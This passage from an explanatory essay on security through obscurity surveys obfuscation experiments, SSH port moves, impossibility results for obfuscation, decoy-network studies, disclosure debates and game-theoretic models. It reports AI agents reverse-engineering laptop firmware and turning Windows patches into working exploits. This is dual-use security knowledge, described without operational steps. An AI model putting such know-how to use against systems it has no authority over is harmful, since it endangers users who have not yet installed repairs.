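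Opaque predicates made the students take about 50% longer but did not stop them. The students succeeded slightly more often on the obfuscated code, but that difference could be due to chance. Ceccato and colleagues had expected opaque predicates to work better than renaming because they are more sophisticated. They explain that a student could change one part of the program without understanding all of it, and that anyone who ran the program could see which branches it used. Renaming made it harder to find the right part.

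The attacker's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as the obfuscation. In another of the experiments, 13 bachelor's students in London failed in all 17 of their attempts to change renamed code. The PhD students succeeded in 60% of their attempts on renamed code. The groups were in separate experiments, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that obfuscation can stop a beginner while only slowing an expert.

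#### The fastest attacker

For a product with many copies, the fastest attacker matters more than the average one, because the fastest can write a program that carries out the attack and give it to everyone else. Ceccato and colleagues therefore also compared the best times. They single out two tasks in which renaming made the fastest attack 10 and 25 times slower. The fastest student needed only about a minute with the plain code, so renaming added nine minutes in one task and 24 in the other.

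The PhD students' best times are less encouraging for defenders. In four of their eight tasks, the fastest student with renamed code was at least as quick as the fastest with plain code. The fastest successful attack on renamed code took no more than ten minutes in any of the eight. When an attack works on thousands of copies, that is almost no discovery time per copy.

#### Hiding the data

Developers can also obfuscate a program's data. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2017) tested a method called VarMerge, which packs several numbers into one. For example, it can store 3 and 5 together as 21,474,836,483, which is 3 + 5 × 2³². An attacker reading the code has to work out how to split the large number before they can tell what the program does with each part.

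Fifteen students at a university in Turin attacked two lottery programs written in C. In one they had to find the winning numbers written into the code, and in the other they had to make the program draw only numbers from 1 to 20. Each student attacked one program in plain form and the other in obfuscated form, with about an hour and three-quarters for each. Viticchié and colleagues found that obfuscation did not significantly change how many students succeeded, but it cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time by a factor of six.

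The researchers calculated that figure by dividing one by each successful student's time in minutes and adding up the results. A student who finishes in five minutes counts as much as ten who each take 50, so the figure does not mean that a typical attack took six times as long. With only 15 students, one or two quick ones could change the total a great deal.

#### Reading without a computer

A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to read short pieces of code and predict their output. The students had pencils and paper but could not run the code, search the internet or use a language model.

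Participants answered 40% of the questions correctly with plain code and 31% with code that combined renaming and a scrambled order of execution. They took about 140 seconds per question with plain code and about a minute longer with obfuscated code. Each type of code had only about 120 answers. If those answers were independent, chance alone would produce an accuracy gap this large about one time in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence that obfuscation caused more errors.

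Nguyen and colleagues found that scrambling the order of execution reduced students' accuracy more than renaming did, although the results of Ceccato and colleagues might suggest the opposite. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In a program of 1,000 lines, an attacker uses names to find the few lines he needs. Nguyen's students had fewer than 15 lines of original code, so they didn't need to search, but they had to follow every step. They also could not defeat the scrambling by running the program, as an attacker normally could.

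In all three experiments, students attacked small programs for a few hours at most. The results cannot show how long a commercial product would hold out against a skilled team with better tools and months to spend. Even doubling the attack time could be useful if it turned one month into two and the developer replaced the code every six weeks. Ceccato and colleagues recommend combining obfuscation with regular replacement for this reason. But the ratio they measured over a few minutes may not hold over months.

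### Moving a service to another port

Administrators often use a service called SSH to control computers remotely. It normally listens on port 22, but some administrators move it to another port to avoid attackers who try only the usual one. The move may delay a determined attacker by only a minute or so, but it could reduce attacks from people who scan the whole internet for easy targets.

In *A Comparison Study of SSH Port Activity*, Bruneau (2019) used a honeypot, a decoy computer that records connection attempts, to compare traffic to two ports. Over seven days, port 22 received only about 50% more traffic than port 2222. On those figures, moving SSH from 22 to 2222 would avoid about a third of the traffic. However, 2222 is a popular alternative that attackers know to try, so a port chosen at random might attract much less.

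Another security practitioner, Wanner, reports a much larger drop but gives no figures. He says he receives so few attacks that he often has to test his defences to be sure they are working. His experience and Bruneau's week of data both concern the volume of attacks, and neither shows how long the move would delay someone trying to reach one particular computer. Fewer automated attacks can still be useful, because they leave fewer log entries and make a serious attempt easier to notice.

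### Could perfect obfuscation exist?

The students attacked particular methods of obfuscation, and a better method might have stopped them. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked how good a method could possibly be in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper.

Ideally, obfuscation would turn a program into a virtual black box. With limited computing time, an attacker could learn no more from the obfuscated code than from running the program on inputs of his choice and looking at the outputs. If this were possible for every program, a developer could safely put a secret key in a program and give the program to an attacker.

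Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The idea behind the proof uses two programs, C and D, which both contain the same two long random numbers, a and b:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and outputs 0 for any other input.
- D takes another program as its input and runs it on a. D outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker can run C and D but cannot see their code. He has almost no chance of guessing a, so C outputs 0 every time he tries it, and he cannot tell it from a program that always outputs 0. D does not help him, because he would need to give it a program that turns a into b, and he does not have one.

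Suppose the attacker has obfuscated copies of both programs. Without understanding C, he can give its obfuscated copy to D, which outputs 1, so he knows that C does not always output 0. No obfuscator can prevent this, because it has to preserve what C does. The attacker has learned something from having the code that he could not have learned from using the program.

Barak and colleagues combined these ideas in a single program and strengthened the result. For certain programs, an attacker who has the code of any working version can quickly reconstruct the original source code, while someone who can only run the program cannot learn one particular bit of it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as does most of modern cryptography.

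Barak and colleagues proved the theorem using programs built specially for the proof, which they describe as somewhat contrived, so other programs may still be possible to obfuscate. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need to understand an ordinary game or banking app. But they also constructed encryption methods that are secure by the usual definition, yet whose key can be recovered by anyone who has a program that encrypts with it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good cipher stays secure when its key is inside a program on the attacker's computer, however well an obfuscator scrambles the program.

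#### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, has become an important subject in cryptography. Suppose P and Q are programs of the same size that give the same output for every input:

P(x) = Q(x) for every x

If two programs P and Q are the same size and compute the same function, an indistinguishability obfuscator O turns them into O(P) and O(Q), and nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of the two they have been given.

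O(P) still reveals any fact that every program doing the same job must reveal, so this guarantee does not ensure that O hides any particular secret. But O hides at least as much as any other method could. Suppose another method turns P into a version Q that hides a secret well. Anyone who has Q can run O on it, so O(Q) reveals nothing that they could not learn from Q. If the developer first pads P with useless code to make it as long as Q, an attacker cannot distinguish O(P) from O(Q), so O(P) hides the secret too.

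Cryptographers proposed the first plausible construction of such an obfuscator in 2013. Its method can be public because its protection comes from random choices it makes each time it runs, which work like a key, and from a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard. If the problem is hard, the obfuscator passes the disclosure test. The methods in the student experiments have no comparable guarantee. An attacker who knows a program uses VarMerge can look for the packed numbers, although he still has to spend time working out how to split them.

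Obfuscation is therefore not always security by obscurity.

### Decoys that attackers know about

Researchers can use decoys to test directly whether a control needs secrecy, by telling only some attackers about them. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed such an experiment with more than 130 professional red teamers, whose job is to break into networks so that the owners can fix the weaknesses.

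Each participant attacked a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real computers. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that responded to a scan almost exactly as real computers would, but every attempt to break into a decoy failed. The researchers also told about half of the participants, including some with decoys and some without, "There may be deception on the network."

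Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of the first day for 123 participants. One of their measures was the number of times an intrusion detection system would have noticed an attempt on a real computer with EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows:

| Decoys on the network? | Warned about deception? | Participants | Average EternalBlue alerts on real computers |
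|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 0.87 |

The decoys still helped despite the warning. Participants who faced decoys and knew about possible deception made the fewest of these attempts on real computers. They also targeted an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who faced decoys without a warning, based on the targets they entered in a common attack tool.

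Other measures also suggest that decoys slowed people down. Participants typed an average of 23 commands aimed at real computers when there were decoys on the network, and 32 when there were not. Evidence of stolen files turned up for six participants with decoys and 13 without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants without a warning took an average of 129 minutes to target their first real computer with the attack tool, and those with a warning took 175, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

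The warning had no statistically significant effect on participants whose network had no decoys, though it did affect what some of them believed. One complained that the network was "filled with deception" and blamed the deception for a wasted day. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think a bluff might work better on a real network, where old equipment and careless users produce more oddities for an attacker to misinterpret.

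The decoys also helped detect attackers. Every participant who faced decoys set off at least one decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. The first alarm came after an average of 12 minutes for participants who had been warned about the deception and 21 minutes for the others, apparently because some of the warned participants went looking for it. An early alarm helps a defender satisfy Schwartau's rule only if somebody responds to it, and nobody was defending the network in this experiment.

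#### Does a vague warning count as disclosure?

The warning was much less than full disclosure because it did not mention decoys, how they worked or what would trigger an alarm. Under the disclosure test, an attacker should know all of this and lack only the key, which here is the list of decoy addresses.

An earlier pilot came closer. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes how a team of three experts attacked a working research network four times, at intervals of about six months:

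1. The team did not know about the decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the computers on that part of the network but attracted 83% of the attacks.
2. The team knew that there were decoys. The experts became more cautious and changed their targets, but they did not get better at telling decoys from real computers.
3. The researchers told the team that there were decoys, but had removed them. The experts confidently identified some real computers as decoys and never realised that there were none.
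4. The decoys were back, and the team had their user guide and marketing material. The experts still found them harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what set off the alarms and managed to avoid them.

In the last attack, the decoys failed as an alarm once the attackers had read the manual, so the alarm relied on obscurity. They kept some value as an obstacle, because the experts had to use older, slower tactics and avoid sending traffic across the network. Publishing the manual would therefore remove some of the decoys' value to the owner, but not all of it.

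Three people is a very small sample, and because each took part in all four attacks, they may have learned from one attack to the next. In the larger experiment, the decoys doubled the number of computers on the network, so some of the delay may have come from having more to examine. Ferguson-Walter accepts this but points out that owners who use decoys in practice also add them to a network. The participants also had much less time than usual, since more than half said a typical job lasts a week or longer. An attacker with a month might identify the decoys that fooled almost everyone in a day-long test.

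A separate experiment supports the finding that deception slows attackers. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested deception on individual computers rather than across a network, and found that it prevented participants from completing a task that involved stealing data. According to Ferguson-Walter, the participants spent 3.5 times as many minutes trying to connect to decoys as to real computers.

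Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues (2025) studied a network of SSH honeypots over a long period in *Attacks Come to Those Who Wait* and concluded that attackers are increasingly aware of honeypots. Some search for them, and others use them for their own purposes. A simple decoy that fooled professionals in 2017, when most of the Tularosa sessions took place, may therefore delay attackers less now.

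### Is AI shortening the delay?

The experiments with students measured how fast people can read code without help from AI. Language models can now do much of this work, and several commentators have concluded that hiding a mechanism no longer delays attackers long enough to be useful. One is Antipov (2026), whose Russian news article *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* ("AI is finally destroying 'security through obscurity'") draws on an article in The Register. He writes that AI agents can analyse closed components, device software and rare protocols so quickly that secrecy no longer gives defenders the head start it once did.

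Two of his examples concern hidden mechanisms. The security company Positive Technologies found that a language model could change and rebuild an Android app in a few minutes at very little cost, and the app still worked. The owner of an HP laptop used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse the software that starts the computer. He found the mechanism that protected it against changes and unlocked 55 hidden settings. Neither example is a controlled experiment, and neither shows how long a person would have taken without AI. But a laptop owner with an agent and standard tools has far fewer resources than the specialist team that spent months on police radios.

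AI could matter most for unskilled attackers. In the student experiments, obfuscation was most effective against beginners, and an AI system can supply much of the skill they lack. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks in general. Skilled attackers still get better results from AI, but most current systems can carry out attacks automatically, increasingly with little prompting. The essay warns that people who gain the ability without the skill often do not belong to a professional community or follow its rules.

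AI reduces D, the discovery cost in the earlier formula. If it reduces D from $100,000 to $1,000, the gang that attacks burglar alarms for a gain of $5 per house needs 250 houses to make a profit instead of 25,000. Hiding a mechanism is then no longer worthwhile for many smaller products that were previously not worth attacking. A control with a good key loses much less protection, unless AI also helps attackers find a flaw in the mechanism or its surroundings.

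#### Secrets that only need to last until a repair

AI also affects temporary secrets. When a company releases a patch for a flaw, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find out what changed. Once he has worked out how to exploit the flaw, users who have not installed the patch are at risk. Developing an exploit this way used to take long enough that administrators often had days or weeks to install the patch.

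Antipov reports a test in which Anthropic gave its experimental model Mythos Preview the old and repaired versions of Windows components. In less than six hours, the model produced working demonstrations of attacks on 18 of 21 flaws. For eight of them, it built a complete attack that would give an ordinary user more control over the computer. An administrator who waits a week to install an update can therefore no longer rely on the update being hard to analyse.

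The repair reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, so the test does not show that AI can uncover every hidden mechanism in six hours. The figures show how short the delay has become, but without a comparison with human experts, they do not show how much of the reduction is due to AI.

Open-source projects can also reveal a flaw before they release its repair. Maintainers often agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while they prepare the repair, but they may still discuss the program and change its code in public. In August 2026 the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argued that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, and that embargoes have therefore become less effective. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument and his recommendation that projects prepare and release repairs faster.

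His argument is compatible with keeping some flaws secret for a time, but a long embargo now gives attackers more opportunities to notice a clue, and each clue takes less work to follow up. An unexplained code change that once looked too minor to investigate may now be worth giving to an AI agent.

Speeding up repairs is harder than speeding up attacks. Antipov cites a test by the password-manager company 1Password, in which AI wrote 6,080 repairs for six recently disclosed flaws. Only 26% fixed the flaw completely without significantly changing what the program did. Another 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. An attacker can try many attacks and keep one that works, but a maintainer has to be sure a repair is correct before sending it to every user.

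## Are systems safer overall when their workings are hidden or open?

Hiding how a system works slows attackers, but it also slows the people who would report its flaws. Hall and colleagues, who argue for transparency, accept that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its design is secret, because attackers first have to work out the design. The dispute is over whether secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders the people who report flaws, and what each group does with the flaws it finds.

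### The case against keeping flaws quiet

In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. They wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards.

Supporters of openness argue mainly that news of a flaw travels faster among attackers than among defenders. In parts of the hacker subculture, people gain status by revealing a flaw or sharing code that exploits it. Security professionals who keep quiet to avoid helping attackers may therefore keep the news only from other defenders, who could otherwise look for a fix or protect themselves in the meantime.

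Bellovin and Bush give the example of a weakness in the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 1995, Bellovin described how intruders could use this weakness to break into computers. Attackers had known about it long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush think the defenders' lack of knowledge probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

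They supported giving the manufacturer a short warning before a flaw was published, with enough time to test the repair, because they blamed inadequate testing for much of the trouble. Their draft offers expert judgement and one example rather than data, and it expired without becoming a standard. It also deals mainly with known flaws. The case for openness is stronger for these than for designs, because a defender who learns of a flaw can act on it immediately.

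### When does hiding help?

In wartime, Americans were told that "loose lips sink ships", but programmers say there is no security through obscurity. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, Swire tried to explain when each is right.

Swire asks the reader to imagine a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser may well fall in. Anyone who sees this happen will walk around the pit next time, and can tell everyone else where it is. Hiding the pit therefore works best under three conditions:

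- The attacker has only one try.
- The attacker learns little from a failed try.
- Attackers do not share what they learn.

Swire points out that all three come down to how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

Mass-market software meets none of the conditions. Suppose a program has 12 hidden routes to a forbidden function, 11 of which permanently freeze the program. Someone with a single copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it on the first try. Someone who can get more copies and tries the routes in random order will find the safe one in 6.5 tries on average, and can then publish it.

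In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, since anyone can run it as many times as they like. Swire replied that this is not true of software on someone else's computer, which the attacker may not always be able to reach. His reply works for an online service but not for a program that attackers can install on their own computers.

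Some systems meet the conditions. To disable an electricity grid, an attacker might have to knock out several control centres in the right order. Small probes would not reveal how the whole grid responds, and the attacker cannot rehearse the full attack, so a hidden defence could surprise him.

A defender can also make repeated attacks more like first attacks by changing the defence. If the householder fills in the old pits every night and digs new ones at random, an attacker's map from the day before is useless. Giving each user a separate cryptographic key has a similar effect. Swire suggested selling software in five, fifty or five million slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might fail on the next, though he recognised that the variations could cause new bugs.

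#### Hidden cameras

Swire thought the case for openness was weaker for surveillance than for other defences, because surveillance can stay secret after it is used. An attacker who falls into a pit discovers it, but a hidden camera can record a hundred burglars without any of them noticing. The defender has to be careful about using the recordings, because publishing a picture would reveal that the camera exists and perhaps where it is.

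In the First World War, British intelligence decrypted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to see the telegram without letting Germany know that they could read its codes, so they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. They went on reading German messages.

Swire's distinction fits the small decoy experiment in which three experts learned to avoid the alarms once they had read the manual.

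#### Weighing both effects

In a later article, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compared how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military secrecy |

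An army can identify its own soldiers and order them to change a defence, so it gains little by telling the public. A software company with millions of customers cannot tell them all about a repair without attackers hearing about it too, and it cannot order customers to install the repair. The company therefore needs openness more than the army does and is harmed less by it.

Cases are hardest to judge when disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, praised an earlier draft of the article but called its model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each factor as high or low without giving numbers. The model therefore cannot show which of two large effects is larger.

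Swire also disagreed in part with Bellovin and Bush about how fast attackers learn. Security experts told him that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that someone else wrote, and if a step fails, they do not know how to fix it. Defenders therefore often have time to prepare a repair before they announce a flaw. They probably have less time now that AI agents can help attackers fix a failed step.

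### Could the two effects cancel out?

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, proved in 2002 that under certain ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He explains the result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

Anderson used a model from the study of software reliability. Testers find the easy bugs first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. After t hours of testing, the rate at which someone finds another bug is roughly

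K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. A lower K means better code. With K = 1, after 10,000 hours of testing an attacker would need about 10,000 hours to find the next bug.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and only the attackers lack it, the attackers' rate falls to K/(λt). But if the testers also lacked the code, their t hours of work were worth only t/λ hours, and they left more bugs behind. The attackers' rate is then

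(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

Hiding the source code slows testers and attackers by the same factor, λ, so the two effects cancel. If λ = 5, testers who spend 10,000 hours without the code do work that would have taken 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the code could then find one of the remaining bugs in about 2,000 hours, while an attacker without it would need five times as long, or about 10,000 hours.

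Anderson argues that hiding source code also slows outside testers, who soon do most of the testing of a large commercial product. The company's own testers still have the code, but even if outsiders are 100 times less efficient, 20,000 of them do as much useful testing as 200 insiders. The argument is weaker for a product that few outsiders test, because the insiders' advantage then lasts longer.

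#### What breaks the symmetry

The result assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson did not think real systems met these assumptions. He wanted the theorem to help people see which departures from them matter, and he described many.

Attackers can use a disclosure as soon as they understand it, while defenders benefit only once they install a repair, which can be delayed. A study of IBM's mainframe software found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also put off installing a repair in case it breaks something else. Anderson thought most network attacks at the time exploited published flaws that already had repairs.

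Bugs can also be related, so that finding one helps people find others. Banks use special processors to protect the PINs of cash cards. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took an interest in these processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Hiding the processors' workings may have delayed attacks for two decades, but it also left the banks relying on equipment with many undiscovered faults.

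Openness may also affect how well code is written and tested. Programmers may be more careful if they expect strangers to read their work, and users of open software may find it easier to report problems. However, a company can pay people to do dull but important work that volunteers avoid, such as checking the code that controls a smartcard reader.

Publicity can push companies to fix flaws, but it does not always work. Anderson's team once gave a company advance notice of a flaw, and the company spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

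#### Finding one bug is easier than finding them all

Anderson also calculated the odds for a system with a million obscure bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker looking for any bug will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find only about 1,000 bugs, so there is about a 0.1% chance that the defender has already removed the one the attacker finds.

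In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla concluded from this kind of calculation that if bugs really are so numerous and unrelated, fixing one hardly makes the software safer, while announcing the fix helps attackers break into every copy that has not received it. Anderson reports that Rescorla studied databases of known flaws and found that discovering flaws reduced the number left to find very slowly.

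The argument is weaker if attackers and defenders tend to find the same bugs, because each repair then removes a flaw that an attacker was likely to find. Its strength also depends on how much searching defenders can do. In Anderson's example, defenders would need a billion hours of searching to find about 63% of the bugs. No company could have paid people to search for that long, but it might become possible if machines do the work.

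### Obscurity as a game

In Anderson's model, attackers and defenders search for bugs without learning about each other. Pavlovic argued in *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) that a defender can gain an advantage by studying the attacker.

Pavlovic based his argument on a distinction from game theory. A player's secrets are things like the cards in a poker hand, and a player's type is how that person tends to play. Players know each other's types but not their secrets in a game of imperfect information, and know neither in a game of incomplete information. For a lock, the mechanism is the type and the key is the secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the attacker knows the type, which makes security a game of imperfect information. Pavlovic asked what happens when both sides are uncertain about each other's type.

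He described a game in which an attacker and a defender have equal forces and borders of equal length. Each player can see the opponent's next move only in places that lie between parts of his own territory. A defender who waits inside a round fortress sees very little. An attacker who surrounds it can see where it is weakest and strike there repeatedly.

The defender can instead give up some ground as bait. When the attacker moves in, the defender has territory on both sides and can watch the attacker and prepare for the next move. Pavlovic concluded that this strategy wins in the long run if the defender starts with enough territory and the attacker keeps taking the bait, but he admitted that real attackers are less predictable. Decoy computers, called honeypots, use the same idea, and the long-running study of honeypots suggests that attackers are learning to recognise the bait.

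#### Hiding the attack instead of the system

Pavlovic also proposed a kind of obscurity that does not require a hidden mechanism. He accepted that attackers can usually obtain a program's code, but argued that they still have to work out how to attack it. He suggested measuring security by how much computation it takes to derive an attack from a description of the system. Ideally, this would be very hard, but it would be easy to derive a better defence from a known attack.

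His example involves P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it, and there is a $1 million prize for settling the question. If a thief could break into a bank account only by finding a proof, the account could safely hold $1 million, because the thief would leave behind a proof worth more than the money. The proof, and therefore the attack, probably exists but is extremely hard to find.

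This is not security by obscurity in the strict sense, because the bank could publish the whole system and still be safe until someone found the proof. Pavlovic did not explain how to build such a system and left important parts of the measure for later work. The system's protection would also weaken as people and AI systems get better at finding proofs and attacks. His argument supports watching attackers and making attacks hard to devise, but gives little support to a control that fails as soon as someone reads its code.

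### Who would search a closed system?

In October 2026, Park and Park published what they describe as the first rigorous model of security by obscurity. They asked who would choose to search an open system and who would choose to search a closed one, whereas Anderson had asked how much openness helps attackers and defenders.

In this model, the players are people who look for flaws in a system. A benign player reports a flaw so that the owner can repair it, while a malicious player exploits or sells it. The first player to find a flaw wins the system. A system counts as more secure if a benign player is more likely to win it and a malicious player is less likely to.

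The simplest version of the model has two players and two systems, identical except that one is open and the other closed. Each player can search one system or neither. Searching the open system takes no effort, while searching the closed one takes effort k, for work such as reverse engineering. A malicious player who wins gets a reward V_B, and a benign player who wins gets a smaller reward V_G. The model reflects interviews with security researchers, one of whom described the price of a flaw as "life-changing money". People who report flaws usually get a better reputation or a modest payment.

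If several players search the same system, the more skilled are more likely to win. Player i, whose skill is sᵢ, wins with probability

w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ))

where w is a number that rises with skill. A player with no rival on a system is certain to win it.

A player searches the closed system only if the better chance of winning there is worth the cost:

V × (chance of winning the closed system − chance of winning the open one) > k

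#### A worked example

Suppose V_B = 10, V_G = 2 and k = 3. A malicious player will search the closed system if this raises the chance of winning by more than 3/10 = 0.3. A benign player would need a gain of 3/2 = 1.5, which is impossible because a probability cannot be greater than 1. So only malicious players will search the closed system.

Suppose also that both players are equally skilled and that each has a 10% chance of being malicious. A malicious player has a 95% chance of finding the flaw first in the closed system and a 55% chance in the open one, because the rival is probably benign and searching the open system. The gain of 0.4 is enough to make the malicious player search the closed system. There is then a 19% chance that a malicious player finds the closed system's flaw first and an 81% chance that nobody searches that system. In the open system, there is a 99% chance that a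 benign player finds the flaw first, and malicious players don't search it.

The result reverses, and hiding works, if the closed system is hard enough to search. If k rises to 6, a malicious player needs a gain of 0.6 in the chance of winning to justify switching, but leaving a shared open system for an empty closed one raises that chance only from 0.5 to 1. Both players therefore search the open system, where a malicious player wins 10% of the time, and nobody attacks the closed one.

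Park and Park's Lemma 1 excludes this second case because it assumes that V_B is at least 2k. In the example, V_B is 10, so a cost k of 3 qualifies and a cost of 6 does not. According to the lemma, if someone wins the closed system, that winner is more likely to be malicious than the winner of the open system.

Lemma 1 applies only if someone wins, so it does not by itself prove that open systems suffer fewer attacks. Suppose that people search a closed system only 10% of the time and 60% of the winners are malicious, while people always search an open system and 20% of the winners are malicious. Malicious players make up a larger share of the closed system's winners, but they win it only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for the open system.

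#### Many players and many systems

Park and Park dealt with this problem by adding more players. In the larger model, the number of players varies at random around an average, and the systems can differ in value. Each player's reward is the system's value multiplied by the player's motivation. Malicious players tend to be more motivated than benign ones, though some benign players may be more motivated than some malicious ones.

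Theorem 1 covers one open system and one closed system and has three parts:

- If both systems have a winner, a benign winner is more likely on the open one.
- With enough players, the open system is more likely to have a benign winner even when the chance that nobody searches is included.
- With enough players, the closed system is also more likely to have a malicious winner, provided that very high motivation is clearly more common among malicious players than among benign ones.

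With enough players, someone is very likely to search the closed system. If five players search a system on average, the chance that nobody searches it is less than 1%. Competition also reduces each player's chance of winning, so only highly motivated players will still search, and a larger share of them are malicious.

Theorem 2 extends the result to any fixed number of systems with different values and search costs. To compare all the closed systems with all the open ones, Park and Park calculate the share of the value that malicious players win:

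BadWin = (sum of each system's value × its chance of a malicious winner) / (sum of each system's value × its chance of any winner)

If β is the proportion of players who are malicious, then

BadWin for closed systems > β > BadWin for open systems

as long as anyone searches a closed system at all. With enough players and the same condition about high motivation, the theorem also compares every open system with every closed one. Each open system is more likely than any closed system to have a benign winner and less likely to have a malicious one, whatever the systems are worth.

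#### How many players are enough?

Park and Park calculated upper limits on the average number of players needed, assuming 20% of players are malicious and both systems have a value of 1. In the table, the skill ratio is the advantage of the most skilled player over the least skilled one in a contest.

| Benign players' average motivation, compared with malicious players' | k = 0.5, skill ratio 1.2 | k = 1, skill ratio 2 | k = 2, skill ratio 5 |
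|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 75% | 8 | 16 | 63 |
| 95% | 15 | 54 | 4,303 |

These are cautious estimates, so the true numbers may be much lower. A popular operating system easily attracts a few dozen people who look for flaws, but a small company's internal program may not. More players are also needed when benign and malicious players have similar motivation, because the result depends on the difference in their motivation.

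#### What the model leaves out

The theorems assume that at least some benign players, however few, can search an open system without effort. This is plausible, since people sometimes find flaws by accident. If searching took everyone even a little effort, only the most motivated would search open systems when the number of players was very large, as with hidden ones, and the difference between the two could disappear. Park and Park expect openness to remain safer for realistic numbers of players, but the theorems do not prove it.

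The model also ends when someone finds the flaw, so a benign win counts as good for security even if the owner ignores the report or customers never install the repair. Anderson and Rescorla worried about these delays. Park and Park note that AI tools already find flaws faster than developers can deal with them. They suggest this could discourage benign players and so strengthen their result, but a backlog also makes each benign win less useful to the system's users.

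The model also omits the company's own security staff. They have the source code and earn a salary, so k does not apply to them and they do not have to compare systems. A company with a large, capable team may therefore do better with closed software than the model predicts.

In the model, "open" also covers promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, both of which a company can do without publishing its code. In the worked example, a payment that raised V_G from 2 to 8 would reduce the gain a benign player needs from 1.5 to 0.375, close to the malicious player's 0.3. Threatening researchers has the opposite effect. When NXP went to court over the travel card article, it made such research riskier for people who publish under their own names, but not for criminals.

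AI could reduce the difference between open and closed systems by making reverse engineering easier. If k fell from 3 to 0.3, a benign player with V_G = 2 would need a gain of only 0.15, so some benign players would search the closed system again. Hiding the system's workings would then keep out fewer attackers and fewer people who report flaws.

### Comparisons of real systems

The models describe ways that openness could help or harm, but only data can establish which effects are large. The available comparisons are rough, and many are more than 20 years old.

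Anderson compared Windows, which is closed, with GNU/Linux, which is open. People were reporting about 50 security flaws a year in each. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so under his model it should have had much more testing and been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He saw no sign of this, and guessed that better code or more effective testing made up the difference for Linux. But the number of reported flaws depends on how many exist, how hard people look for them and how willing they are to report them.

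Hoepman and Jacobs cite evidence from 2001 that developers released fixes for open-source software almost twice as fast as for closed software. This would shorten the wait for a fix, but not the time users take to install it. Users of open-source software can also fix it themselves if the developer has gone out of business or lost interest.

Leaks of closed source code have provided evidence for both sides. After parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows NT leaked, someone published an attack based on it within days, which supports the claim that hiding code delays attackers. When code for Diebold's voting machines appeared on the internet, researchers found serious programming errors and security flaws, which supports the claim that secrecy lets bad code survive. Hoepman and Jacobs expect a company that opens its code to face more danger at first but have better security later.

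Openness can create risks if a project lets strangers contribute code. In November 2003, Linux developers found a back door hidden in what looked like a harmless error check. Hoepman and Jacobs blame the way such projects accept contributions rather than the publication of the code, since a project can let everyone read its code without letting everyone change it.

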